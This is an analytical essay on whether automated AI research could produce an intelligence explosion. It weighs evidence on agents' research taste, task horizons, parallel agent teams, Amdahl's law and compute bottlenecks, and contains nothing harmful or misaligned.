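But someone else had chosen the question for every task. Progress on each task also had to be measurable, so all eight belong to the part of research that people can score. A laboratory's hardest decisions come earlier, when it picks which of a hundred possible questions deserves a year's work. The fixed coding agent also leaves out what researchers often learn by handling the code themselves, for instance that an exciting result is really a bug.

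ronbodkin separates two kinds of research taste, and TasteVal mostly provides evidence about the kind AI can practise on quick results. It doesn't show that AI has also become better at judging whether a higher score means a more useful model, which is the skill Lambert cares about most.

Some evidence about ideas comes from frontier work. For a report published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI interviewed its researchers about the origins of its latest models. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". One had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

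"Helped to generate" could mean anything from spotting a pattern in a chart to proposing the whole method. Even so, the change happened between two consecutive versions of one model, and it involved pretraining, where Lambert expected agents to need two to three years.

### A proof as a test of originality

Lambert also doubted that models would make the original discoveries that lead to a new kind of AI. Eight months later, in November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a major conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

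They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Generations of mathematicians had failed to find a proof, so it is hard to argue that models can only recombine what people already know how to do.

Someone on Lambert's side can reply that mathematics is a special case. In September, Lambert had already called its progress an exception to how current methods generalise. A proof checker gives exact feedback using little compute, so a model can make and discard millions of attempts. The goal was also fixed, so nobody in 2026 had to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving or argue afterwards about whether the result counted. But an AI researcher with a new architecture has to train a large model to find out whether it works,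 and colleagues may still disagree about whether it makes users better off.

That reply explains why the result could be trusted, but not fully how the model found it. Lean can reject false steps, but almost all of the endless true statements about prime numbers are useless for this proof, and Lean can't pick out the useful ones. Claude and Alpöge had to keep choosing approaches that no program could score until much later, which is a kind of research taste. If training on checkable problems can produce that taste in mathematics, it may produce some in AI research too.

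Results are still much harder to check in AI research than in mathematics. In October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Those mistakes were found quickly because mathematicians agree on what counts as an error. In AI research, a wrong explanation of why a model improved can survive for years, because the model did improve.

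So the proof is strong evidence against the view that models can't have deep ideas, but much weaker evidence against Lambert's view that models will struggle to choose the aims of research, because Bernhard Riemann supplied the aim.

### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would differ from the intern mainly in not needing its tasks to be well defined or its work to be directed by people.

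The company's November figures measure how well agents do the jobs that its researchers delegate to them. The Rundown AI reports the success rates below, which count only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents roughly doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months and improved even more on the longer ones. Some of this gain may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. But researchers may also have begun to delegate harder tasks, in which case the gain would understate how much the models improved.

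In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares such data with the forecasts. He estimates time horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google and compares them with the horizons that benchmarks imply, all at an 80 per cent success rate. By his estimates, the benchmark horizon for the same models is 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by factors of 111 and 114, respectively. For 1 September, he puts the benchmark horizon of the most capable models at 26.7 hours, 133 times his estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google.

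Dividing 26.7 hours by those last two ratios gives about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The published success rates roughly support the twelve-minute figure for OpenAI, even though its agents finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's method assumes that success falls along an S-shaped curve with each doubling of task length. Drawing that curve through OpenAI's two October rates, with three and six hours as rough midpoints, gives an 80 per cent horizon of about fifteen minutes.

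The same calculation shows why people can read these data so differently. The 50 per cent horizon rose from a little under an hour in March to more than two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80 per cent horizon barely moved, from about thirteen minutes to seventeen. Agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks, but on this estimate they still failed a fair share of short ones. This is consistent with Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. However, the estimate relies on a curve fitted to only two points, and the 80 per cent horizons lie far below both.

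The first of Naam's three objections to his own comparison is that the ECI may not be the best measure. He converts ECI scores into METR time horizons, which grow exponentially as scores rise linearly, so an error of a few points in a score multiplies the estimated horizon. Such an error could change his ratios a lot, but one large enough to erase a factor of 33 would be surprising.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead. METR's evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, while Naam uses almost no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His Google figure, which describes Gemini 4 Argon, also went out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, looked like a large leap over Argon only two weeks later.

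The third objection is that some tasks are impossible for any agent, because researchers ask for things that can't work or change their minds halfway. If a quarter of delegated tasks were like this, whatever their length, October's success rates on the rest would be 61 and 47 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon would rise from a quarter of an hour to about an hour. Naam's ratios would shrink to roughly a quarter of their size, but the gap would still be wide.

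Differences in whose time is measured could explain more of the gap. When METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, it also had contractors fix problems in its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. METR's benchmark mostly reflects the time of skilled people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the time of its own researchers, who know the codebase, twelve minutes of their work might take an outsider one to three and a half hours. That alone could reduce Naam's factor of 33 to about two to seven.

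Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate how reliably agents do real research work, but the true gap is likely much smaller than his largest numbers. The gap also matters less than it would have a year ago. The AI Futures Project once called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI (Transformer, *Against the METR graph*), but the project's forecasts had moved away from it by August 2026. METR itself has doubts about its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published the day before Naam's essay, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

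OpenAI's numbers may even overstate how well the agents do the work Lambert has in mind. In the company's September report, a classifier judged success only on tasks whose outcome it could establish. The excluded tasks probably include much of the open-ended research, where nobody can tell for months whether an answer was good.

Google's own assessment is closer to Lambert's than to the fast-takeoff forecasters'. The safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved. Google published the report in October, before Carbon, so its staff had not yet worked with its best model for long.

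Some of OpenAI's data, however, doesn't fit a simple division between work that can be scored and work that can't. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. That software has some of the clearest performance measures in the industry, such as speed and cost per answer. Agents evidently also struggle with large jobs that have many connected parts, even when it is easy to tell whether the result works. Longer training on bigger projects might solve that problem without improving agents' sense of what is worth doing.

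Another of OpenAI's figures suggests that writing code was never the main limit. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold, while experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Researchers might be running out of experiments that seem worth trying, as Lambert would expect, or they might equally lack the chips to run more.

### When researchers become ten times as productive

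The September disagreement between Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill also depends on this step. O'Neill expects a tenfold gain years later than Schulman does because he thinks people will keep absorbing the results and choosing the next experiment.

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup requires AI to take over at least 90 per cent of a researcher's work, even if it does its share instantly. O'Neill could therefore accept a very optimistic forecast about coding without changing his timeline.

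TasteVal, which came out a month later, is directly relevant to half of his reason. If a model already picks experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 experts, a researcher could let it make many of those choices without reading every result first. The benchmark also comes close to testing the assumption under which Millidge found two years plausible. The result should move O'Neill's estimate towards Schulman's.

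It shouldn't move it all the way. O'Neill also worried about memory and context length (how much material a model can process at once) when he explained why AI would take years to surpass top experts at everything. Millidge saw learning on the job as a main uncertainty even for ordinary office work. Schulman, the most optimistic of the three about research, said matching top experts would require AI to learn over longer periods and to settle into a job as a new employee does. Judgement about a research programme comes largely from remembering what failed two years ago and why. A model that starts each project without those memories has to rely on notes, which rarely record the reasons well.

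### Fast algorithms and slower everything else

Even if AI takes over the choice of experiments, the models it builds might improve mainly at building models. Cunningham and colleagues describe this case by distinguishing narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI valuable in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so self-improvement can accelerate without gains in broad capability.

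Whether broad capability accelerates as well depends on how much of each gain in algorithms it receives, and on how that share changes. In the model, the condition is

total elasticity of the narrow loop + change in passthrough > 1

Passthrough is the percentage rise in broad capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The second term is the percentage change in passthrough for the same 1 per cent rise. If passthrough stays constant, the second term is zero and the two kinds of capability accelerate together.

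Suppose the narrow loop has a total elasticity of 1.3, which is enough for a runaway, and passthrough falls by half a per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The sum is 0.8. Each tenfold gain in efficiency then doubles the rate at which algorithms improve but cuts the growth rate of broad capability by more than a third. If passthrough starts at one, broad capability never rises more than about sevenfold, however good the algorithms get. This would look like an intelligence explosion inside the laboratory, but a hospital using the models would see a few years of good progress and then very little.

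Passthrough might fall because better algorithms can't replace missing data. A laboratory can generate many coding problems and check the answers overnight, but it can't generate data on how thousands of patients responded to a new treatment. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that ordinary scaling will make AI better than people at optimising algorithms before it does so for other practical tasks, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

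Lambert could therefore be right in a second way. His March argument holds only if agents remain unable to do much of the research. His October forecast, in which agents automate pretraining research without becoming generally superintelligent, requires only that passthrough falls. TasteVal and the Riemann proof weaken the March argument, but they barely affect the October forecast because they both concern work where a result can be checked.

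The split between narrow and broad is a simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. An acceleration confined to easily checked work would still cover much of mathematics and most programming, and software runs a large part of the economy. Progress could also spill over into other fields. For instance, an algorithm that let models learn from far fewer examples would help most in fields where data is scarce.

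## What thousands of agents add when they work in parallel

In the simple argument, the huge research staff comes from copying an AI that matches the best researcher. Lambert's second friction is about how much those copies would add. He expects people to run out of work to give them, and similar models to repeat one another's ideas. Better agents might need less direction but still have similar ideas.

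### The part that stays slow

Lambert applies Amdahl's law to the first problem. Suppose AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work in a research project. Making that part ten times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast, and making it a hundred times as fast makes the project 9.2 times as fast. The limit is 10 times, because the other tenth of the work is still done at the old speed.

The table applies the law to the researcher in Lambert's Interconnects essay, who might be able to direct forty agents but not four hundred. The table assumes that the agents split their share of the work perfectly among themselves.

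| Share of work that agents can divide | 4 agents | 40 agents | 400 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 29 | 80 | 100 |

If 90 per cent of the work can be done in parallel, going from 40 agents to 400 adds only a fifth to the speed, so a researcher who can't direct 400 agents loses little. If 99 per cent can, the same researcher loses most of the possible gain.

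The main reply to Lambert is that AI can take over directing the agents, which would raise the limit. Lambert expects AI managers to run out of good tasks too.

Under Amdahl's law the amount of slow work is fixed, but his researcher has to spend more time directing as the number of agents grows. If each agent needs twelve minutes of attention a day, forty agents fill an eight-hour day and any more sit idle. If agents improve until they need only two minutes each, the same person can direct 240. One person can therefore come to direct many more agents before AI takes over any of the directing.

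Amdahl's law is also too strict if researchers can replace slow work with fast work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general ceiling for the case where AI has unlimited compute:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Here *p* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *σ* is zero, a project needs every task in fixed proportion, and the ceiling is the one given by Amdahl's law. With *p* at 90 per cent, the ceiling rises from 10 to about 18 if *σ* is 0.2, and to 100 if *σ* is 0.5. The rise to 100 is as large as the one from automating nine-tenths of the remaining human work with *σ* at zero. A laboratory substitutes in this way when it runs ten cheap experiments instead of having its best researcher spend a week choosing one.

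### Agents that have the same idea

Suppose each of a hundred agents has a 1 per cent chance of finding a breakthrough. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If their attempts are perfectly correlated, the agents all succeed or all fail, and the chance stays at 1 per cent. If they form ten independent groups of ten identical agents, the chance is just under 10 per cent, the same as for ten independent agents.

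Copies of one model have the same parameters and often get the same instructions, so they tend to favour the same approach. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by having groups of small open models answer questions from seven benchmarks. On school mathematics, increasing the number of agents with the same persona from two to sixteen raised the accuracy of the group's vote only from 86.5 to 89.7 per cent. Across the benchmarks, two agents that differed in model, prompt or tools could match or beat sixteen identical ones.

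Those questions had known answers, which makes them a weak guide to research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested agents on an open problem: how to train a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model provides. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. When they all started from the same prompt, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers. A second team, in which each agent had a different starting direction, improved much faster and reached a better result. In five days, it closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong one. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23 per cent.

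The direction that made the difference was only a sentence or so from a person, such as a suggestion to use interpretability tools or to reweight the data. Anthropic describes these starting points as intentionally ambiguous. Each was enough for days of work by an agent, which suggests that one researcher could direct far more than forty agents. But AI was worse than people at providing varied starting points. In preliminary tests, the agents did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because the pool leaned towards the same few approaches.

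In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that human direction no longer helped, at least on a different set of problems. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults in language models to fix. The agents converged on similar methods even more than before. On sycophancy, agreeing with whatever the user believes, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Yet thirty runs that began from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as thirty where the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, and teams that explored more broadly didn't score higher.

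Repetition evidently does little harm when the popular method works and only needs refining. The faults in this study were well known, and every team began with a survey of published methods, so the agents had plenty of human direction before anyone gave them an idea. The two studies used different problems as well as different models, so they can't show that newer models need less variety. A hundred similar agents would waste the most effort on an unsolved problem with no good method in the literature.

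Letting agents talk to one another can also make their ideas less varied. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes this mainly to how groups interact, not to a weakness of the underlying model. If so, a company can address it by changing how its agents interact, without waiting for a better model.

### A hundred agents on one problem

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of organising a hundred agents. The twelve tasks ranged from writing fast chip code to formalising a proof, and a program could score every attempt. Each agent ran a fairly small open model for twelve hours.

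When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, the first fifty achieved 81 to 100 per cent of the gain from a hundred. Statistics alone explains some of this. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.5 for a hundred attempts, 3.2 for a thousand and 3.9 for ten thousand. Each tenfold increase in agents brings a smaller improvement than the last, even if the attempts are independent.

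Ten separate teams of ten agents, each with its own forum, scored 27 per cent higher on average than a hundred agents working alone. On the proof task, the best team scored 55 out of 100, compared with 19 for the best lone agent. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried putting all hundred agents in one team, that team scored 8 to 30 per cent lower than the ten small teams. It also scored lower than a team of 64. Agents quickly copied a teammate's best solution, which helps a small team but leads a large one to settle on a single approach too early.

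Adding an AI manager lowered scores. On a hydrogeology task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share their findings only through it. Lambert predicted this when he wrote that the limit on directing agents would soon apply to models. The evidence is thin because Wang and colleagues tested only one manager design on three tasks and ran each large team size only one to five times. In the largest teams, the forum's index showed only new and unread posts, so poor tools may explain part of the decline.

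A Microsoft system got more out of large teams of agents by having no manager. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents choose their own sub-tasks, announce them to the others, and merge finished work into a shared codebase. The agents had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, without internet access. A single agent's version passed 34 per cent of the tests, compared with 51 per cent for 128 agents and 55 per cent for 1,024. In the larger groups, some agents came to specialise in merging and others in reviewing particular kinds of code.

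So AI can direct a thousand agents on some projects, which supports the main reply to Lambert. But the returns fell steeply, and the last eightfold increase in agents added only four percentage points. The effect on speed is a better test of Amdahl's law. Eight agents first passed 30 per cent of the tests at the 90-minute check, and 128 agents did so at the 30-minute check, so 16 times as many agents were about three times as fast. Amdahl's law gives that ratio if agents can divide about 95 per cent of the work, which would limit any number of agents to roughly 20 times the speed of one. This estimate is rough because the checks came half an hour apart.

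The type of task probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A document converter has many separate parts that a thousand agents can each work on improving, but chip code has to be a single fast program, so most of the hundred versions are discarded. Results from other research agents look more like the second case. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the largest team of agents never performed best. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits its results with a formula that depends only logarithmically on both the number of agents and the time they have.

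### A ceiling that has to keep rising

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks limits of this kind could persist even after AI does all research, including directing it. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. A company that doubles its factories can at least double its output, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery, because a second copy of a blueprint is almost worthless.

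Standard growth models allow for some duplicated work but assume that the penalty for it stays constant. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, going from a thousand to a million multiplies the pace by about 32, and going from a million to a billion multiplies it by 32 again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a harsher rule, in which researchers take on the easily divided tasks first and the pace rises only with the logarithm of their number. Under that rule, going from a thousand researchers to a million doubles the pace.

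Trammell instead proposes that a field can use only so much research effort at once. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test each improvement before they know what to try next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more people test ideas at the same time. He calls such tools parallelization technology, and he includes systems for coordinating AI agents among them. Under his proposal, effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them together.

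What happens after full automation depends on how fast that technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing supply of AI researchers, the usual forecast of an intelligence explosion is unchanged.
- If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, research speeds up once and then doesn't keep accelerating.

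This weakens Eth and Davidson's case for a software explosion. Forecasters estimate the returns to research from decades when the number of researchers grew slowly. Trammell thinks the ceiling rarely mattered in those decades, so we can't use the historical data to estimate where it is or how fast it would rise. The data can still rule out an explosion, because in his model no explosion occurs on fixed inputs if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown.

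He doesn't claim that the ceiling will stop or even delay an explosion. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can read one another's logs without years of training, so he expects automation to cause a sharp, one-time rise in the ceiling. He also thinks variety could eventually become a strength of AI teams. Today a hundred copies of one model share the same biases, and he remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain, so future AI teams could be more varied than human ones.

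The agent studies suggest that there is a limit to how many agents can usefully work in parallel, but that it can be raised. Teams of agents running one small model got worse somewhere between 64 and 100 members, while the Microsoft system was still improving slightly at 1,024. The models and tasks also differed, so better coordination may not explain the whole difference. Still, a shared codebase and a rule for claiming sub-tasks are ordinary software, which agents already write well. Trammell's first and second cases therefore look more likely than the third for work with many separable parts. Coordination software helps much less when each experiment depends on the one before.

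### Ten times as many or ten times as fast

Cotra estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. She means that each researcher gets ten days of work done per calendar day, as if AI let them think, read, type and do everything else ten times faster. She distinguishes this from giving each researcher the output of a ten-person team, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

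Forecasts often treat more researchers and faster researchers as interchangeable. Like the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) counted 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, as 900 times as much labour. But the 30 copies have to divide the work and may repeat one another. A single researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has neither problem, and can also finish steps that must happen in order more quickly, except for the experiments themselves. Under the square-root rule, a laboratory would need a hundred times as many researchers to match a tenfold increase in speed.

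If Cotra's estimate is right, AI must be accelerating more than 90 per cent of research labour, but Anthropic's August figure for work that AI completes with only high-level supervision was 26 per cent. Both can be right only if AI also greatly speeds up the work that people still supervise closely, or if researchers have shifted towards projects that suit AI.

Extra speed is clearly better than extra numbers for people, but this is less clear for current agents, because many stop making progress if they work on one problem for too long. Running an agent twice as fast is much like giving it twice as long. On a machine learning task, Wang and colleagues found that going from six hours to twelve raised an agent's average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours, using the same total agent time as the longer session, scored more than five points higher than one.

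Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that one reason agents stall is that they make smaller and smaller edits as their record of past attempts grows. Clearing the record partly fixes this. On a programming contest problem, letting a stalled agent continue improved its score by 1.6 per cent, while deleting everything except its best solution and starting again improved it by 4.5 per cent, at about half the cost. A team of four agents improved by 9.2 per cent when restarted in the same way.

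They also tried Karpathy's autoresearch task, the closest of these tests to frontier AI research. Four agents working separately on a single agent's budget did no better than one agent working alone. That could still count as a success for parallel work, because the four might reach the same result in a quarter of the time, but a single agent is easy to match if it stalls early. Four agents that shared their solutions and periodically started afresh beat the single agent by about 2 per cent. Until agents can work productively for much longer, a laboratory may gain more from additional copies than Cotra's comparison with people suggests.

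### Four thousand problems at once

These limits matter little when each agent works on its own problem. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal model in fields as different as group theory and lattice cryptography. In October the company worked on a far larger scale, giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Retraction Watch reported that the company then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, a little over 9 per cent of the total.

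Correlation between agents does little harm when they work on separate problems. If every copy has the same blind spots, they will all fail on some kinds of problem, but solving one problem doesn't make the solution to another redundant. Twice as many problems of similar difficulty should yield about twice as many solutions. The agents also don't have to agree on an approach or merge their work.

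The agents also needed little direction, but only because mathematicians had spent decades writing down questions they couldn't answer. Checking was easier than in most fields too. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could verify. The rest needed human readers, so even in mathematics the time people have for checking could limit progress.

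Parts of AI research resemble the mathematics run. A laboratory can ask separate agents to speed up a thousand kernels, build a thousand training environments or hunt for a thousand bugs, and most of that work can be checked with a test. But the results all have to go into one model. Two changes that each save 5 per cent of training compute may interfere with each other, and a new environment that improves coding may make the model worse at conversation. A person or an agent has to find combinations that work, which Lambert considers the most important skill in a researcher. The run is therefore good evidence that thousands of agents can be productive at once, but weak evidence that they can build a better model together.

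### Testing whether people are still the limit

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to improve the training of a small language model. Researchers could see how many agents can work in parallel before extra ones mostly repeat others' work, and how far that number rises with better coordination tools. This would measure the returns to parallel work. To find out whether people are the limit, researchers would have to vary the amount of human direction and keep the agents, chips and time the same.

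Chen and colleagues ran a small version of that test, with thirty runs on each side, on problems that people had chosen and could score. A convincing version would use a joint project, such as a complete post-training recipe for a frontier model. In half of the runs, the company's best researchers would set the directions and reassign agents as results came in. In the other half, AI would do both. The finished models would go to users who didn't know whether people or AI had directed the work. If the two groups of models were equally good, and stayed so when the company ran ten times as many agents, human direction would no longer be the bottleneck.

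Without such an experiment, a company could look at where work is held up. People are the limit if chips and agents stand idle until a researcher reads the results and thinks of the next task, but not if finished proposals pile up waiting for busy chips. Badly designed software can look like a shortage of hardware, though. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a project that ran more than a thousand agent sessions, agents queued for chips that were only about 13 per cent busy. Changes to the software, mainly to the queue, raised the number of ideas tested per hour 3.6-fold with no extra agents or chips.

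## Does research stall without more compute and data?

Even if AI took over every research task that people do now, including directing other agents, experiments would still need chips and new models would still need data to learn from. Economic models of automation often omit these needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, covers how well AI can replace human thinking but leaves shortages of compute for experiments and training to later research.

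### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Extra research labour helps most when it can stand in for experiments. A researcher with more time can study old results more carefully or work out on paper that an idea will fail, but some questions have no answer until somebody trains a model. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, expresses how far one can replace the other. In the standard formula, research labour *L* and experiment compute *K* both start at 1 and have equal weight:

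research effort = (½*L*ˢ + ½*K*ˢ)^(1/*s*), where *s* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

If *σ* is exactly 1, research effort is the square root of *L* × *K*.

If *σ* is 0.5, then *s* is −1. If AI then raises research labour tenfold and the company gets no new chips, research effort rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times its old level. The table gives the results for other elasticities and for larger increases in labour.

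| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

The top row is Amdahl's law for a project where agents can share half the work. The 0.83 row matches a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which puts the limit at about 30 even with unlimited superintelligent researchers.

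Compute can therefore be a bottleneck in the economist's sense and still allow a fast takeoff. At thirty times today's pace, a company would do ten years of research in four months. Getting near that pace would take an enormous amount of labour, though, since a thousandfold increase gets only a third of the way. Lambert's case would be much stronger if the limit were twice today's pace, but Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the lowest limits.

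### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

An explosion in the strict sense is harder to get than a fast takeoff. Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* when an explosion could happen with a fixed stock of chips. They started from Jones's equation, in which yearly improvement equals *L*ᵃ × *A*ᵇ and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and replaced labour (*L*) with the combined research effort above. They assumed that the AI is as good as a human researcher and that better algorithms let the company run more copies of it.

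If *σ* is above one, efficiency can explode when *a* + *b* is greater than one. If *σ* is exactly one, the same condition applies, except that *a* is first multiplied by labour's share. If *σ* is below one, *b* alone must be greater than one, because a shortage of experiments eventually cancels the benefit of more labour. With *a* at 0.7, *b* at 0.5 and a labour share of one half, the values to compare with one are 1.2, 0.85 and 0.5, so only the first case produces an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that *b* is above one, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

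The right weight for compute may also be more than half. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) gave compute two-thirds of the weight and set *σ* to one. This cut their estimate of the returns to research about threefold, to below the level needed for an intelligence explosion.

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. If a 1 per cent fall in the price of chips relative to wages led companies to raise compute per employee by more than 1 per cent, *σ* is above one.

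Measured this way, *σ* came out at 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts experiments close in size to the largest models of the day, because tests on a tiny network may reveal little about a huge one. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

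An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory keeps the same staff but uses a hundred times as much research compute. That response implies an elasticity of 2. But if its largest model has also become a hundred times as big, the laboratory can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each one costs ten times as much relative to wages. The laboratory has not replaced any experiments with staff despite the higher cost, which implies an elasticity of zero.

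The data behind both estimates are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong would do little harm if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant. The near-frontier regression also has training compute on both sides, so its close fit is not much evidence for it. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

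Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with only DeepMind's data, without 2024, and with only the years from 2020, and the two versions still disagreed. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the raw-compute estimate dropped to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but the estimate is now below one rather than above it. The difference from one is within the margin of error. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 limits research effort to a little over 300 times its starting level, which would rule out an explosion in the strict sense but still allow a fast takeoff.

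Whitfill and Wu don't think it is obvious which version is right. The raw-compute version has better data, but accounting for the size of frontier models completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still called the findings inconclusive.

They would like laboratories to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Since that is expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap but probably too imprecise. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour raises research effort by 33 per cent if *σ* is 0.5, 41 per cent if it is 1 and 46 per cent if it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about a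 tenfold increase in researchers would separate the cases better, but managers would have less experience to base their answers on.

### Getting more out of each chip

A company with abundant AI labour would also use it to save compute. Agents could run smaller experiments, choose them better and write code that uses each chip more efficiently. All three would raise *K* in the formula without new chips.

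Better research choices could make a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the best human experts on TasteVal is like having 2.3 times as many chips. In the worked case with *σ* at 0.5, research effort would then grow 3.7-fold instead of 1.8-fold. Anthropic has found a similar trend in its own research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models.

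More efficient algorithms can help in the same way. If a new method halves the compute needed to train and run a model, the company can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Labour and compute then grow together, so research effort doubles whatever the value of *σ*, and compute is no longer a bottleneck.

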